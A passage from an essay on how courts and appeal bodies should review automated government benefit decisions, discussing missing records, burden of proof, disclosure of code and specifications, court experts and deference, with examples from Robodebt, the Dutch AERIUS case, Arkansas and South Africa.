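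The authority can answer that a correct reading is still correct even if nobody wrote down the reasons for it. If every missing explanation led to a payment, people would receive money that parliament never meant them to have.

The effect of a missing record depends on what the record would have explained. If it would have explained how the authority interpreted the statute, the authority loses only the chance to persuade the judge with the reasons it had at the time. Nobody carries a burden of proof on the meaning of a statute, because the judge has to determine it anyway. A missing record is more serious if the statute gives the authority discretion. A court can't supply reasons for a choice that belonged to the authority, so it should normally send the case back for a proper decision.

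On questions of fact, a claimant usually has to show that she qualifies, while an authority that demands money back has to show that a debt exists. Robodebt shifted the authority's burden onto the people it pursued, who had to look for payslips that were sometimes years old. Even a claimant who bears the burden can't disprove a figure if she doesn't know where it came from. The authority should therefore have to explain the figure's source and what it includes before it can fairly ask her for a payslip.

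If nobody can reconstruct the calculation, an official should decide the claim again from the facts, rather than leave the reviewer to guess what the program did. The official should apply an interpretation of the law that the authority is prepared to state and defend.

### Technical documents and court experts

Sceptics doubt that disclosure helps people who can't read a specification, and the hearing in the AERIUS case gives them some support. The conservation group appeared with one representative and one legal adviser, while the province brought an advocate and at least five other people, most of them with engineering degrees. The judgment runs to 71 pages. A tenant appealing alone against a housing decision would have little chance in such a case.

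But appellants don't have to read everything themselves. The Council of State required only that they be able to have the material assessed, and a tenants' association or a university can do that once for many people. The South African organisations won in the High Court with a plain description of what the system counted, together with accounts from people it had refused. In Arkansas, however, a correct description of the algorithm would not have revealed the errors, because they were in the program that implemented it.

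An appeal body can therefore begin with worked examples and ask for code only if the examples and the decisions don't match. It should also be able to demand a two-page statement of the rule that decided the case, the interpretation behind it and the alternatives, because an authority could comply with a duty to disclose by delivering 3,000 pages without helping anyone.

Judges who need technical help can appoint an expert. In the AERIUS case, the Council of State asked an independent foundation that advises Dutch courts on environmental matters for a report. Both sides commented on it, and four of the foundation's experts answered questions at the hearing. The foundation pointed out that nitrogen could increase near a particular nature area if one farm there expanded and no other closed. This affected the outcome, because the Council found that those who drew up the programme had not shown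 how they took it into account.

The judge has to ask the expert the right question. In Dina's case, the judge could ask, "What would the July release have paid if it had treated each month separately, and how many other claims would change?" Asking "Is the calculation correct?" would only establish whether the program followed its rules.

An expert can also cost far more than the 120 euros Dina is disputing. If 600 people appeal against averaging, the appeal body can select one case and suspend the rest. An expert who charges 15,000 euros then costs 25 euros per appeal. The selected appellant should have a lawyer, because a badly argued case could decide the matter for everyone else.

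### How much weight the authority's reading deserves

Once the reviewer knows what the rule does, the authority will ask the reviewer to give its interpretation some weight. The authority administers the whole scheme and so sees more than the single case before a judge. It may know that month-by-month calculation would encourage employers to bunch wages into a single month, or that a different interpretation would disrupt the budget. And if every tribunal adopts its own interpretation, people with identical incomes will receive different amounts.

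The case against deference is stronger for encoded rules than for ordinary administrative practice. Officials adjust their practice as they meet real cases, whereas a development team may have chosen an interpretation quickly because the register contained one figure and not another. The authority is also a party to the dispute. A court that deferred to such an interpretation could give legal force to a choice made for the developers' convenience.

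Courts differ in how much they defer to an agency's reading of the law. In 2024 the US Supreme Court abandoned a forty-year-old doctrine that had required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Federal judges now decide the meaning themselves, though they may still give weight to an agency's careful reasoning. Canadian courts generally ask whether the agency's reading is reasonable in light of the reasons it gave, so a reading given without reasons is harder to defend. In South Africa's High Court, Judge Twala decided the meaning of "income" without deferring to the government, but refused to set the amount of the grant because budgets are a matter for the executive. The judge instead gave the government four months to produce a plan.

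That division seems sensible for most systems of this kind. A judge should decide what "monthly income" means, but not how generous the supplement should be. For questions that fall between these, the weight a judge gives the authority's reading should depend on the work behind it. A judge has good reason to take a reading seriously if the authority has a dated record with the arguments on both sides, an estimate of who loses and a lawyer's view.
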